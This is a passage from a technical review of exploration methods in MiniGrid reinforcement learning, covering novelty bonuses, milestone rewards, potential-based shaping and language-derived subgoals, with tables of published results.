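where β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β, the fourth earns half of that, and the hundredth a tenth. PPO then trains on the sum of the bonus and the environment's own reward. As the agent gets used to a room, the bonuses there dry up and those behind the next door become relatively more attractive.

Theory supports seeking novelty. An algorithm that systematically tries untried actions can solve a deterministic task in at most S · A · T steps, where S is the number of states. For the 8×8 layout of DoorKey in the table, that is 5.5 million steps. The advantage over random exploration is clearest in MultiRoom-N6, which has few states but a long chain of doors. The bound for systematic exploration there is 6.7 million steps, while the bound based on the effective horizon, which assumes random exploration, is about 2 × 10²³. Seeking novelty should therefore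 help most where random exploration needs a long run of lucky actions to succeed.

However, this guarantee holds only for a single layout and an algorithm that can recognise every state. When each episode has a new layout, the agent is rarely in the same state twice. Almost every count stays at 1, so the bonus no longer distinguishes familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

Random network distillation (RND), the method that Wang and colleagues tested, replaces the counts with an estimate of how familiar an observation looks. It uses two neural networks:

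1. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular.
2. The predictor network sees the same observation and tries to produce the same list.
3. The difference between the two lists, multiplied by a coefficient c, is the agent's bonus.
4. The predictor then trains on the observations the agent has just met, so its error on them, and on others like them, goes down.

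When the agent observes something unlike anything it has seen so far, the predictor makes a large error and the agent gets a large bonus. Because the predictor generalises, the agent gets little bonus for a tenth room that looks like the previous nine, even if it has never been there.

Neither method accounts for whether a state is useful for reaching the goal. With visit counts, the agent earns β the first time it steps into an empty corner and the same β the first time it picks up the key. A room with 15 free tiles has 60 combinations of position and direction, each with its own bonus, and the pickup is just one more event that earns one. Picking up the key does lead to further bonuses, because every tile in the room then counts as a new state. Being in the corner with the key, for example, differs from being there without it. But dropping the key on each tile in turn also creates new states,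 so the agent can earn many bonuses that way without getting any closer to the goal.

RND may favour the corner even more. MiniGrid shows a carried object on the agent's own tile, so picking up the key changes two of the 49 tiles in view, the agent's own and the one where the key lay. Walking round a corner can change dozens. How much RND's prediction error grows depends on its networks, but the method doesn't give a change more weight because it matters to the task. A sentence such as "the agent picked up the key" would distinguish the two events, which is one reason some researchers measure the novelty of language descriptions instead.

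Diaz-Bone and colleagues argue more generally that a good practice goal has to be achievable, novel and relevant to the final task, and that most earlier methods leave out relevance. Their method estimates relevance from the agent's own predictions of how hard it is to get from the practice goal to the final one. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove a limit on the number of episodes needed before the agent can reach the final goal. This limit grows with the distance to the goal and doesn't depend on the size of the space around it. In an empty square grid, doubling the width doubles the distance between opposite corners but quadruples the number of tiles, so the disadvantage of undirected exploration grows with the grid.

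In their experiments on navigation and moving objects, the directed method reached the hardest goals, while standard methods with a curiosity bonus never did. These tasks don't involve keys and doors, though, and the method has to be given the final goal as a state to aim for, which DoorKey doesn't provide. An agent in DoorKey would also have to work out that holding a key brings it nearer to a square it has never seen, and the method's predictions may be no better at this than PPO's are before the first success.

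### How RND did on DoorKey and KeyCorridor

In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.1 for every task. The agent with the bonus then reached the goal in 13.2% of episodes on DoorKey 5×5, in 0.1% on DoorKey 8×8 and in 10.4% on KeyCorridor. All three figures are lower than those without a bonus, and on DoorKey 5×5 the bonus ruined a task that PPO solves unaided. They then tried three coefficients on the two DoorKey tasks, with ten seeds each:

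| | No bonus | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

RND solves DoorKey 5×5 with the smallest coefficient tested, but PPO also solves it without any bonus, so this result shows only that a small enough bonus does no harm. On DoorKey 8×8, where the agent needs help, RND did worse than PPO alone at every coefficient tested.

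A larger bonus may be so damaging because it can give the agent a higher return for wandering than for reaching the goal. Suppose the bonus averages 0.02 per step at a coefficient of 0.1. In DoorKey 5×5, an agent that reaches the green square at step 20 then has a discounted return of about 1.13, of which 0.77 comes from the goal. An agent that wanders until the step limit gets 1.84, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the bonuses. At a coefficient of 0.01, the bonus averages 0.002, and the agent gets 0.80 for reaching the goal but only 0.18 for wandering. The bonuses should fade as the predictor improves, but new layouts in every episode can slow this down. Wang and colleagues don't report the size of the bonuses, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

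A badly chosen coefficient would also fit the paper's FourRooms result. The agent there only has to find the goal square, so a novelty bonus should help if it helps anywhere. Yet with a coefficient of 0.1, the success rate fell from 27.2% to 6.1%. The low scores in the main comparison are therefore weak evidence about whether novelty bonuses overlook keys, since a badly chosen coefficient would produce them even in a task without hidden subgoals.

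The DoorKey 8×8 results with three coefficients are better evidence, but they cover one task, one novelty method and at most 1.9 million steps. Wang and colleagues present RND as a reference point rather than a tuned competitor.

### Better novelty methods and longer training

Defenders of novelty bonuses can point to much stronger results on the same family of tasks. An important one is NovelD, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. It measures novelty with RND but pays for an increase in novelty rather than for novelty itself:

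bonus = max(novelty of the new state − α · novelty of the previous state, 0)

Here α is a fixed fraction, and the agent gets the bonus only on its first visit to a state in each episode. Moving around within a familiar room or going back and forth between two unfamiliar places earns almost no bonus. The largest bonuses come when the agent crosses from a familiar region into an unfamiliar one, for instance by opening a door it has seldom opened. This comes close to rewarding the agent for passing through a bottleneck, without anyone having to specify where the bottleneck is.

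NovelD solved a set of hard MiniGrid tasks, including large versions of KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, within 120 million steps, while the best earlier method had solved about half of them. The more recent *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* measures a state's novelty by how many steps separate it from the states already visited in the same episode, so two views don't count as far apart merely because they look different.

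In principle, novelty bonuses can still lead an agent to hidden subgoals. An agent that keeps exploring unfamiliar states will eventually pick up the key, open the door and reach the reward, but it may need many steps. NovelD's 120 million steps are over 60 times the most that any of Wang and colleagues' agents could take on DoorKey 8×8. A fair comparison would run NovelD or one of its successors on the nine tasks with the same 3,000 episodes, which Wang and colleagues didn't do.

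The number of steps that exploration takes matters more for a physical robot than for a simulated agent. Computers simulate grid worlds so quickly that many research groups can run a hundred million steps. A robot that takes one step per second would need more than three years to take that many.

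## How rewards for intermediate steps shorten the search

A reward for each completed stage lets the agent learn the stages one at a time. Take the chain of three stages that a random agent gets through with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. If only the end of the chain brings a reward, the average wait is

1/0.5 · 1/0.1 · 1/0.2 = 2 · 10 · 5 = 100 episodes

Now suppose the agent earns a bonus at the end of every stage. It completes the first stage after about 2 episodes, earns the bonus and learns to repeat what it did. From then on, it reaches the second stage in every episode and needs about 10 more to get through it. The third takes about 5, so the total is

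2 + 10 + 5 = 17 episodes

For the six stages, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the same reasoning gives the drop from a million episodes to 60. Adding a seventh such stage would raise these numbers to ten million and 70.

This calculation assumes that the agent learns each stage from a single success, but PPO needs more than one. If it needs 50 successes per stage, the three-stage chain takes 850 episodes with bonuses and 5,000 without. The ratio is the same, but only the chain with bonuses fits within the 3,000 episodes that Wang and colleagues allowed.

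The agent must also keep what it has learned, because it has to get through all the earlier stages before it can practise the latest one. If it completes each learned stage only 90% of the time, the six-stage chain takes 79 episodes instead of 60, and at 50% it takes 630.

Finally, the bonuses must start early in the chain and leave no large gaps. With a single bonus after the second of three stages, the agent needs about 20 episodes to complete the first two together and 5 for the last. With a single bonus after the first stage, it needs about 2 episodes for that stage and 50 for the other two together. The total wait is the sum of the waits for each gap, and the wait for a gap is the product of the waits for the stages in it. A bonus after the fifth of six stages saves very little, since the agent needs about 100,000 episodes to earn it for the first time.

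An immediate bonus also helps PPO assign credit. A bonus for picking up the key arrives on the same step as the pickup, so the pickup gets full credit for the bonus instead of a tiny share of the credit for reaching the goal.

### How far back the reward has to travel

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, proved a related result for value iteration. This algorithm already knows where every action leads, and only has to work out which actions are worth taking. It gives every state a value of 0 and then updates all the states together, round after round:

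new value of s = the highest, over all actions, of (reward + γ · old value of the next state)

If the only reward is B at the goal, the first round gives a nonzero value to states one step from the goal, the second to states two steps away, and so on. After k rounds, a state at distance d has the value γᵈ⁻¹B if d is at most k, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always moves to the best next state can find its way from the start once the value has spread back to it, which takes as many rounds as there are steps from start to goal.

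Zhai and colleagues then add equal rewards for milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order and can reach only once per episode. Value now spreads back from every milestone at the same time, and the number of rounds needed is only the longest gap:

rounds = max(start to first milestone, first to second, …, last milestone to goal)

The agent takes the shortest path in both cases.

Their example is a 4×4 grid in which walls leave a route of eight steps, with milestones at steps 3 and 5. Without rewards for the milestones, value iteration needs eight rounds. With them, the route is split into stretches of 3, 2 and 3 steps, so three rounds are enough. The first round gives a value to the states just before each milestone and the goal. By the third round, every state on the route has a value. The value at the start then reflects only the first milestone, but the agent can still reach the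 goal, because the values after that milestone lead it to the second, and the values after the second lead it to the goal.

The theorem uses the maximum over the gaps, while the chain calculation uses a sum. Value iteration updates every state in every round, including states that no agent has visited, so it works on all the gaps in parallel. An agent that has to explore can't practise unlocking the door until it has found the key, so the waits for each step add up. The theorem therefore describes how fast credit spreads through a known map, and doesn't cover how long an agent takes to find the key by chance.

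It also assumes that actions are deterministic and that no reward is negative. The result can fail if there is a penalty on the only route to the goal. In an example with a goal worth 10, a penalty of 1 on the way doesn't stop the agent, but a penalty of 10 makes the trip worth less than staying away.

Zhai and colleagues tested the effect on agents that do explore by training them with Q-learning, which updates only the states an agent visits, on two small MiniGrid mazes. One maze has a single winding path, and the agent earns 10 at the goal and 1 at each marked square on the way. The other, 3-Door, has three routes closed by locked doors, and the agent earns 10 at the goal and 2 for each key or door. The table gives the share of 100 separately trained agents that reached the goal.

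| Maze | Training episodes | Reward at the goal only | With intermediate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 18 | 6% | 59% |
| Single path | 36 | 10% | 100% |
| 3-Door | 40 | 3% | 90% |
| 3-Door | 80 | 10% | 100% |
| 3-Door | 160 | 74% | 100% |

PPO and two other neural-network methods showed the same pattern. These tasks are much easier than Wang and colleagues' nine tasks, since the agent sees the whole maze, the layout stays the same and there is no "drop" action. Even without intermediate rewards, most Q-learning agents solved 3-Door within 160 episodes. The experiment therefore shows that intermediate rewards speed up learning on a task the agent would have learned anyway, but not that they make a task like DoorKey 8×8 learnable.

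### Why the agent must not earn the same reward twice

Zhai and colleagues call a milestone one-way if the agent can reach it at most once per episode. Without this condition, collecting the same reward again and again may be worth more than finishing. In their counterexample, the discount factor is 0.9, the goal pays 10 and ends the episode, and a state next to the goal pays 100 each time the agent enters it. The agent can re-enter that state on every step by walking into a wall. Doing so forever is worth

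100 + 90 + 81 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000

and stepping onto the goal is worth 10. However many rounds value iteration runs, it never finds a policy that finishes.

A smaller reward would solve the problem in this example. If the state gives a reward of b, staying there is worth 10b, so the agent prefers the goal as long as b is below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, b would have to stay below a hundredth of the reward at the goal. Zhai and colleagues recommend small rewards for anything repeatable, and they point to the rewards OpenAI used to train agents on Dota 2, a team video game. Destroying a tower, which can happen only once, gave a reward of between 2.25 and 4.5, while gaining gold gave 0.006.

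Zhai and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in Pacman, where the agent has to eat all the food before a ghost catches it. In one version, the agent gets 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The other versions also reward each piece of food eaten, and one of them adds a reward for each step survived.

| Reward per piece of food | Reward per step survived | Wins after 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
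|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Each piece of food disappears when the agent eats it, so the agent can earn this reward only once per piece. Wins come several hundred episodes earlier with the reward, but the agent trained without it catches up almost completely. The reward for surviving has no such limit, and the agent learns to dodge the ghost instead of eating.

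In standard MiniGrid, an agent can drop a key after picking it up. Zhai and colleagues describe an agent with a key as having it for the rest of the episode, which is true of their own mazes. In DoorKey, the agent can drop the key and pick it up again every two steps. If every pickup earned a reward of 0.5, this loop would be worth about 25 over a 640-step episode at a discount factor of 0.99, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. Rewarding the agent for opening an ordinary door has the same flaw, because "toggle" also closes an open door, so the agent could collect the reward for the first door of MultiRoom-N6 repeatedly. Rewarding it for unlocking a door is safe, because the agent can't lock the door again.

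A milestone bonus is given only once per episode, so the agent can't collect it repeatedly. The reward function therefore has to keep a record of which bonuses it has given, and the agent usually can't see that record. An agent that has dropped the key where it found it may get the same observation as at the start of the episode, although the bonus is no longer available, so its prediction of future reward can't be right in both situations. Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem in their single-path maze by removing the mark from a square once the agent had reached it. *Exploration via Cost-Aware Subgoal Design* (Wang, Poloczek and Jiang, 2019) instead adds the number of completed subgoals to the state.

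### When several routes lead to the goal

If there is more than one route, the milestones can draw the agent onto a longer one. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze called 4-Door. The shortest route takes 12 steps and passes few doors, while the longest takes 24 steps and passes at least three. Every key and every door earns 2. They trained Q-learning agents with a discount factor of 0.9, once with 10 at the goal and once with 1,000:

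| Training episodes | Goal worth 10: success rate | Average steps | Goal worth 1,000: success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 95.5 | 71% | 84.4 |
| 150 | 99% | 24.7 | 100% | 22.5 |
| 750 | 100% | 22.9 | 100% | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 100% | 23.4 | 100% | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 100% | 24.0 | 100% | 12.2 |

When the reward for reaching the goal was 10, the agents settled on the longest route. After discounting, that reward is worth about 3.1 after 12 steps and 0.9 after 24, so the longer route loses only about 2.3, which the rewards for additional keys and doors make up for. When the goal reward was 1,000, the longer route lost about 225, far more than the agents could gain by collecting keys. Those agents eventually found the shortest route, but between 150 and 1,550 episodes they reached the goal every time while still taking detours.

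For tasks with several routes, Zhai and colleagues also proved conditions under which the agent always heads for the nearest milestone and eventually comes within reach of the goal. If h is the shortest distance between two milestones, these conditions can hold only when γ + γʰ is below 1. (The printed theorem also gives a range of rewards for sums above 1, but that range is empty because its lower end is higher than its upper end.) The milestones must therefore be at least 22 steps apart with a discount factor of 0.9, and at least 459 with 0.99. Those in the 4-Door maze are much closer together, but the agents still reached the goal. Zhai and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so for realistic grid tasks the support comes from the experiments rather than from this theorem.

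Of the nine tasks of Wang and colleagues, ObstructedMaze-2Dlh is the most likely to produce a detour, because it has two keys and the agent needs only one. Suppose the reward function gives 0.3 for each key. Fetching the second key might take 20 steps, which reduces the discounted value of the goal by about a fifth. Since the goal is worth at most 1, that reduction is at most about 0.2, less than the bonus for the second key, so the best policy under this reward collects a useless key before finishing.

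### Potential-based shaping

A designer can rule out both loops and detours by taking back the reward whenever the agent undoes its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form that this requires. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When an action takes the agent from s to s′, the agent receives

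F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the environment's own reward. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the discounted sum is

F₁ + γF₂ = γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels out. Over n steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, which leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the designer also sets the potential to 0 when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the policy that was best without it is still the best.

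The argument also works from the middle of an episode. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the paper, shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by Φ(s). This holds for any policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

In DoorKey, let Φ be 1 when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. For an agent that picks up and drops the key twice, the table compares the resulting reward with two bonuses of 1.

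| Step | Action | Bonus for every pickup | Milestone bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Drop | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Pick up | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Drop | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Discounted total | | 1.98 | 1 | 0 |

Carrying the key for longer before dropping it doesn't change the discounted total. Each step with the key in hand brings 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and these small losses exactly offset the gain from receiving the −1 later. This depends on the γ in the formula. With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, picking up the key would bring 1 and dropping it −1, but the loss would count for slightly less because it comes a step later. Each loop would gain 0.01, and repeating it forever would bring a total of about 0.5, which is enough to compete with a slow trip to the goal.

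The slides also cite a well-known case of a reward that was not based on a potential. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The theorem leaves the choice of Φ to the designer. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, but anyone who knew that would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues therefore used rough estimates. One of their tests was a grid in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal, with a cost of 1 per step. Their potential was

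Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals completed so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. With t at 40, the potential is −36 at the start, −28 after the first flag and −4 after the fourth. To write this function, a designer needs only the list of subgoals and a guess at the length of the task.

### What a milestone bonus gives up, and what it gains

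Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy earn the most reward in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless. A milestone bonus doesn't have this form, since the agent keeps the bonus after dropping the key. It is safe only where something else rules out loops and detours, such as the one-way milestones on a single route that Zhai and colleagues assume. DoorKey comes close to that if the agent can collect the bonus only once.

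Zhai and colleagues argue that their conditions are easier to meet than those for a potential, which researchers often approximate with a neural network. That may be true when the potential has to estimate distances. But for a short list of subgoals, a potential is almost as easy to write as a set of bonuses, as the formula for the flags shows.

The case for the milestone bonus is stronger for learning speed, which the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't address. Suppose an agent in DoorKey picks up the key, carries it for 50 steps and then runs out of time. Its shaping rewards are 0.99, then −0.01 fifty times, then −1, which add up to 0 after discounting. But when PPO assigns credit, it reduces the weight of later rewards by about 6% per step. While its predictions of future reward are still zero, the pickup gets a credit of about 0.8, so PPO makes picking up the key more likely.

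This push disappears once PPO has learned to predict the losses that follow, because the value of holding the key is then about −1 and the credit for picking it up is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. Unless the agent has reached the goal by then, it no longer has a reason to prefer having the key. With a milestone bonus, picking up the key keeps earning more than the agent's average until the agent picks it up in nearly every episode. This difference follows from the formulas, but none of the experiments described here tested it directly.

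Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that giving potential-based shaping rewards to a method that stores a value for each action has the same effect as starting it with values based on the potential. Shaping thus gives the method a better first guess, which further experience can overwrite. The laser experiments of Molinghen and Lenaerts, which also used potential-based rewards, showed that such a guess can still be very useful.

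Researchers often mix the two approaches. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) built a version of DoorKey that gives the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. The agent also gains 0.01 for each tile it moves closer to the next subgoal and loses 0.01 for each tile it moves away. It has no "drop" action, so it can't collect the reward for the key twice.

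They measured total reward rather than success rate. Their best method averaged 1.02 in an 8×8 grid, but an agent that only unlocks the door already gets at least 0.6, so the average doesn't show how often the agent reached the goal. They also didn't train the same agents on the original sparse reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the added rewards helped.

The subgoal rewards of Wang, Poloczek and Jiang are a less obvious mixture of potential-based shaping and milestone bonuses. Each subgoal has its own potential, which is highest at that subgoal, and the reward function switches to the next potential when the agent reaches it. Within a stage, going back and forth earns nothing. After the switch, however, the agent no longer loses the old subgoal's potential by moving away. It keeps the difference between the old potential and the new one, which works like a milestone bonus.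 The agent can earn this bonus only once, because the number of completed subgoals never goes down, but the guarantee of Ng and colleagues no longer applies.

### How much faster training gets

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) were among the first to analyse the speed of learning rather than the best policy. They define the reward horizon H as the number of steps an agent has to look ahead before the rewards reveal the best next action. H is the length of the task if the only reward comes at the end, and 1 if every good action is rewarded immediately.

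They then describe an algorithm that tries every possible plan of H steps from each state on the best route. Its learning time grows exponentially with H but doesn't depend on the total number of states. For example, take a deterministic task of 20 steps with seven actions. With a reward only at the end, there are 7²⁰ sequences to try, or about 8 × 10¹⁶. If intermediate rewards reduce H to 5, there are 7⁵ = 16,807 sequences from each of 20 states, or about 336,000 in total. As before, intermediate rewards turn a product into a sum, but here the result is a theorem about an algorithm that has to explore. It doesn't carry over directly to PPO, which learns quite differently.

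Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon leads to a similar prediction. It measures how far ahead an algorithm must search before random play reveals the best action. In a task with six possible actions at each of 100 steps, the effective horizon is about 100 if only one sequence of actions earns a reward, but drops to about 4 if every correct action earns one. Both figures leave out smaller terms.

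To test whether their measure predicted the benefit in practice, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of their 33 MiniGrid tasks with potential-based shaping. They trained PPO and DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, on each version and compared the predicted change in the number of training steps with the actual change. The table also includes an older measure, the effective planning window, which ignores all rewards beyond a certain number of steps. The typical error is the median factor by which the predicted and actual changes differ.

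| Prediction | Correlation for PPO | Typical error for PPO | Correlation for DQN | Typical error for DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Effective planning window | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 12 |
| Measures that ignore the reward | 0.00 | 1.3 | 0.00 | 1.9 |

Correlations of 0.48 and 0.35 are a modest fit, though Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping. Both correlations are well below the 0.81 for the same measure and the difficulty of whole tasks under PPO, and the older measure did better for DQN.

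The last row is more surprising. Measures that ignore the reward always predict that shaping changes nothing, and for PPO their median error was only a factor of 1.3. This means that in half of the comparisons, shaping lengthened or shortened PPO's training time by a factor of 1.3 or less, a very small effect compared with the drop from a million episodes to 60 in the chain example.

Several things could explain the difference. Each of the 33 tasks had a fixed layout, and PPO could solve many of them without help, so shaping often had little to improve. A ratio of training times can also be computed only for tasks the agent solves both with and without shaping, so the comparison probably leaves out tasks it solved only with shaping. And the rewards were all potential-based, so their effect may have faded before the agent reached the goal. Milestone bonuses on changing layouts, where PPO alone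 fails, could have a much larger effect, but none of these 77 versions included them.

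## Why knowing what objects are for helps to find the subgoals

Someone has to decide which events deserve an intermediate reward. A person looking at DoorKey can do this at a glance, because keys open locked doors outside MiniGrid too. The case for letting a language model write the reward relies on the same kind of knowledge, and it has four premises:

1. The task's bottlenecks coincide with events that have ordinary names, such as "unlock the door".
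2. A language model can list those events in the right order from a description of the task.
3. The reward function can detect each event when it happens.
4. Naming the events costs far less than finding them by trial.

If all four premises hold, a few requests to a language model can turn one long search into several short ones. Each premise can fail separately. For example, a model may correctly identify getting the key as the first subgoal but still write code that never detects when the agent picks it up.

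### People playing without object meanings

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on such knowledge. They built a browser game with ladders, spikes, enemies, a key and a door, in which the player wins by taking the key and then reaching the door. Nobody told the players this. A separate group of 120 people played each version. In the versions below, the layout, the rules and the shortest route were the same, and only the pictures changed.

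| What the players saw | Average time | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 1.8 min | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Each object as a plain coloured block | 4.3 min | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Swapped meanings, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 min | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Coloured blocks everywhere, so that objects don't stand out | 7.7 min | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No visual clues to objects, ladders or platforms | about 20 min | about 40 | about 27,000 |

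Nearly all players reached the key before the door when the game used ordinary pictures, but only 42 of 120 did when it used plain blocks. Players who saw the picture of a key could tell that reaching it was a hidden subgoal and that it came before the door. A language model would have to give a learning agent the same information.

However, hiding which things were objects hurt players' performance more than hiding what the objects were for. Players who saw plain blocks could still walk up to each one and see what happened. Some of the human advantage therefore comes from a much simpler rule, which is to touch anything that stands out.

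People and a learning agent with a curiosity bonus also played a smaller game, in which a robot has to reach a princess. People needed about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with altered ones, while the agent needed about 4 million inputs in both cases. That is over 1,300 times as many as people who could recognise the objects, and about 600 times as many as people who couldn't. Recognising the objects only about halved the number of key presses people needed, so the rest of their advantage over the agent must come from other things they know about games and the physical world, or from how quickly they learn.

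### Measuring novelty over descriptions

If bottlenecks have names, an agent that looks for new named events should find them sooner than one that looks for new states. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding language to two exploration methods. In AMIGo, a second network, called the teacher, sets practice goals for the agent. The original teacher picks a tile to reach, while the language version, L-AMIGo, picks a sentence to make true. NovelD rewards increases in novelty, and L-NovelD adds a second bonus for increases in the novelty of descriptions. Only L-AMIGo replaces states with language, since L-NovelD keeps the original bonus. L-NovelD did worse when that bonus was removed.

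The descriptions came from BabyAI, a platform built on MiniGrid. BabyAI has 652 possible messages, such as "open the red door", and a program produced one whenever the agent completed the matching action. The experiments used no language model. The table gives the reward the agents earned from the environment on the six MiniGrid tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results. Each method had five runs per task.

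| Task | AMIGo | L-AMIGo | NovelD | L-NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridor-S3R3 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| KeyCorridor-S4R3 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| KeyCorridor-S5R3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| ObstructedMaze-1Dl | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlhb | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ObstructedMaze-1Q | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Over these tasks and seven others based on the computer game NetHack, language raised the average from 0.57 to 0.84 for AMIGo (a relative gain of 47%) and from 0.41 to 0.76 for NovelD (85%). With NovelD, the advantage from language grew with the size of KeyCorridor. That fits the first premise, because a larger grid has many more states but hardly any more named events. The size of the gain is less certain, because NovelD had solved large versions of KeyCorridor in its designers' own experiments, so a weak baseline may explain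 part of it.

Names alone aren't enough to identify the subgoals, though. A successful episode in these MiniGrid tasks requires only 6 to 12 of the 652 messages. When Mu and colleagues gave agents a fixed reward for every message, the agents kept collecting rewards for the easiest ones, such as going to the nearest door, and did worse than agents with no added reward.

Another test replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" might be 1 and "go to the blue door" 2. L-NovelD did about as well with numbers as with words. L-AMIGo did better with words, by 0.20, but was still competitive with numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the messages sort states into events, rather than from their wording. That sorting still depends on human knowledge, because BabyAI's designers decided that opening a door deserves a message and stepping into a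 corner doesn't.

*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022), published at about the same time, supports this reading. In a simulated three-dimensional house, agents with an RND bonus based on captions learned to lift objects 33% faster than agents whose bonus was based on images. In another experiment, the bonus depended on how badly a network predicted the caption of a scene. The researchers replaced the true captions with ones assigned by random visual features, while keeping each caption about as common as before. Agents trained with the false captions failed at the two harder tasks, placing an object on a bed or tray and finding a particular toy. The groups into which captions sort states therefore have to follow differences that matter in the world, and having fewer groups is not enough.

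### Planning with renamed objects

The language model has to choose the dozen useful events out of hundreds. In the one DoorKey 8×8 run for which Wang and colleagues print the code, Haiku's first reward function, written before it received any training results, rewarded the agent for picking up the key and opening the door. But DoorKey is an easy test, because its mission text mentions the key, the door and the goal in that order.

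Harder tests come from research on planning. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Researchers can replace every name in the puzzle without changing the rules, so that a statement that one block is on another becomes "object a craves object b". The two versions are the same problem for a conventional planning program.

Early language models depended almost entirely on the names. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names, one with misleading names and none with random strings. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model trained on planning tasks that still produced actions from the original puzzle when given a renamed description. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) reports that PlanGPT, another model trained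 for planning, failed completely on a navigation puzzle when its locations' names were no longer based on their coordinates.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with obscured ones. Newer models do much better with obscured names. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the renamed puzzles, which may have been in its training data. On four others that it didn't recognise, it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks after the renaming, although it had to reason at greater length.

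Names still affect some reasoning models. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B's accuracy on Blocksworld ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the replacement names. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports a case where o4-mini solved 60% of the tasks with obscured names, and 98% when it was asked to translate the names back into ordinary ones.

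These results suggest that a model can find subgoals in two ways. It can reason from the stated rules, which strong models now do even when the names mean nothing, or it can fill in unstated rules from what it knows about the objects. The planning tests always state the rules in full, but a short task description may not. If the description never mentions that the key opens the door, the model has to infer this from the word "key". A model that fails the planning tests could still find the subgoals in DoorKey, because the tests require a complete plan, often a long one, while DoorKey needs a list of only three events.

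None of these tests asked a model to write a reward. The closest experiment in MiniGrid changed pictures instead of words. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to pick out short clips of an agent's past attempts that showed progress. The agent then trained more often on those clips. On DoorKey 16×16, DQN agents trained this way reached a 100% success rate, compared with 80% for a standard method of choosing past experience and 24% for random choice.

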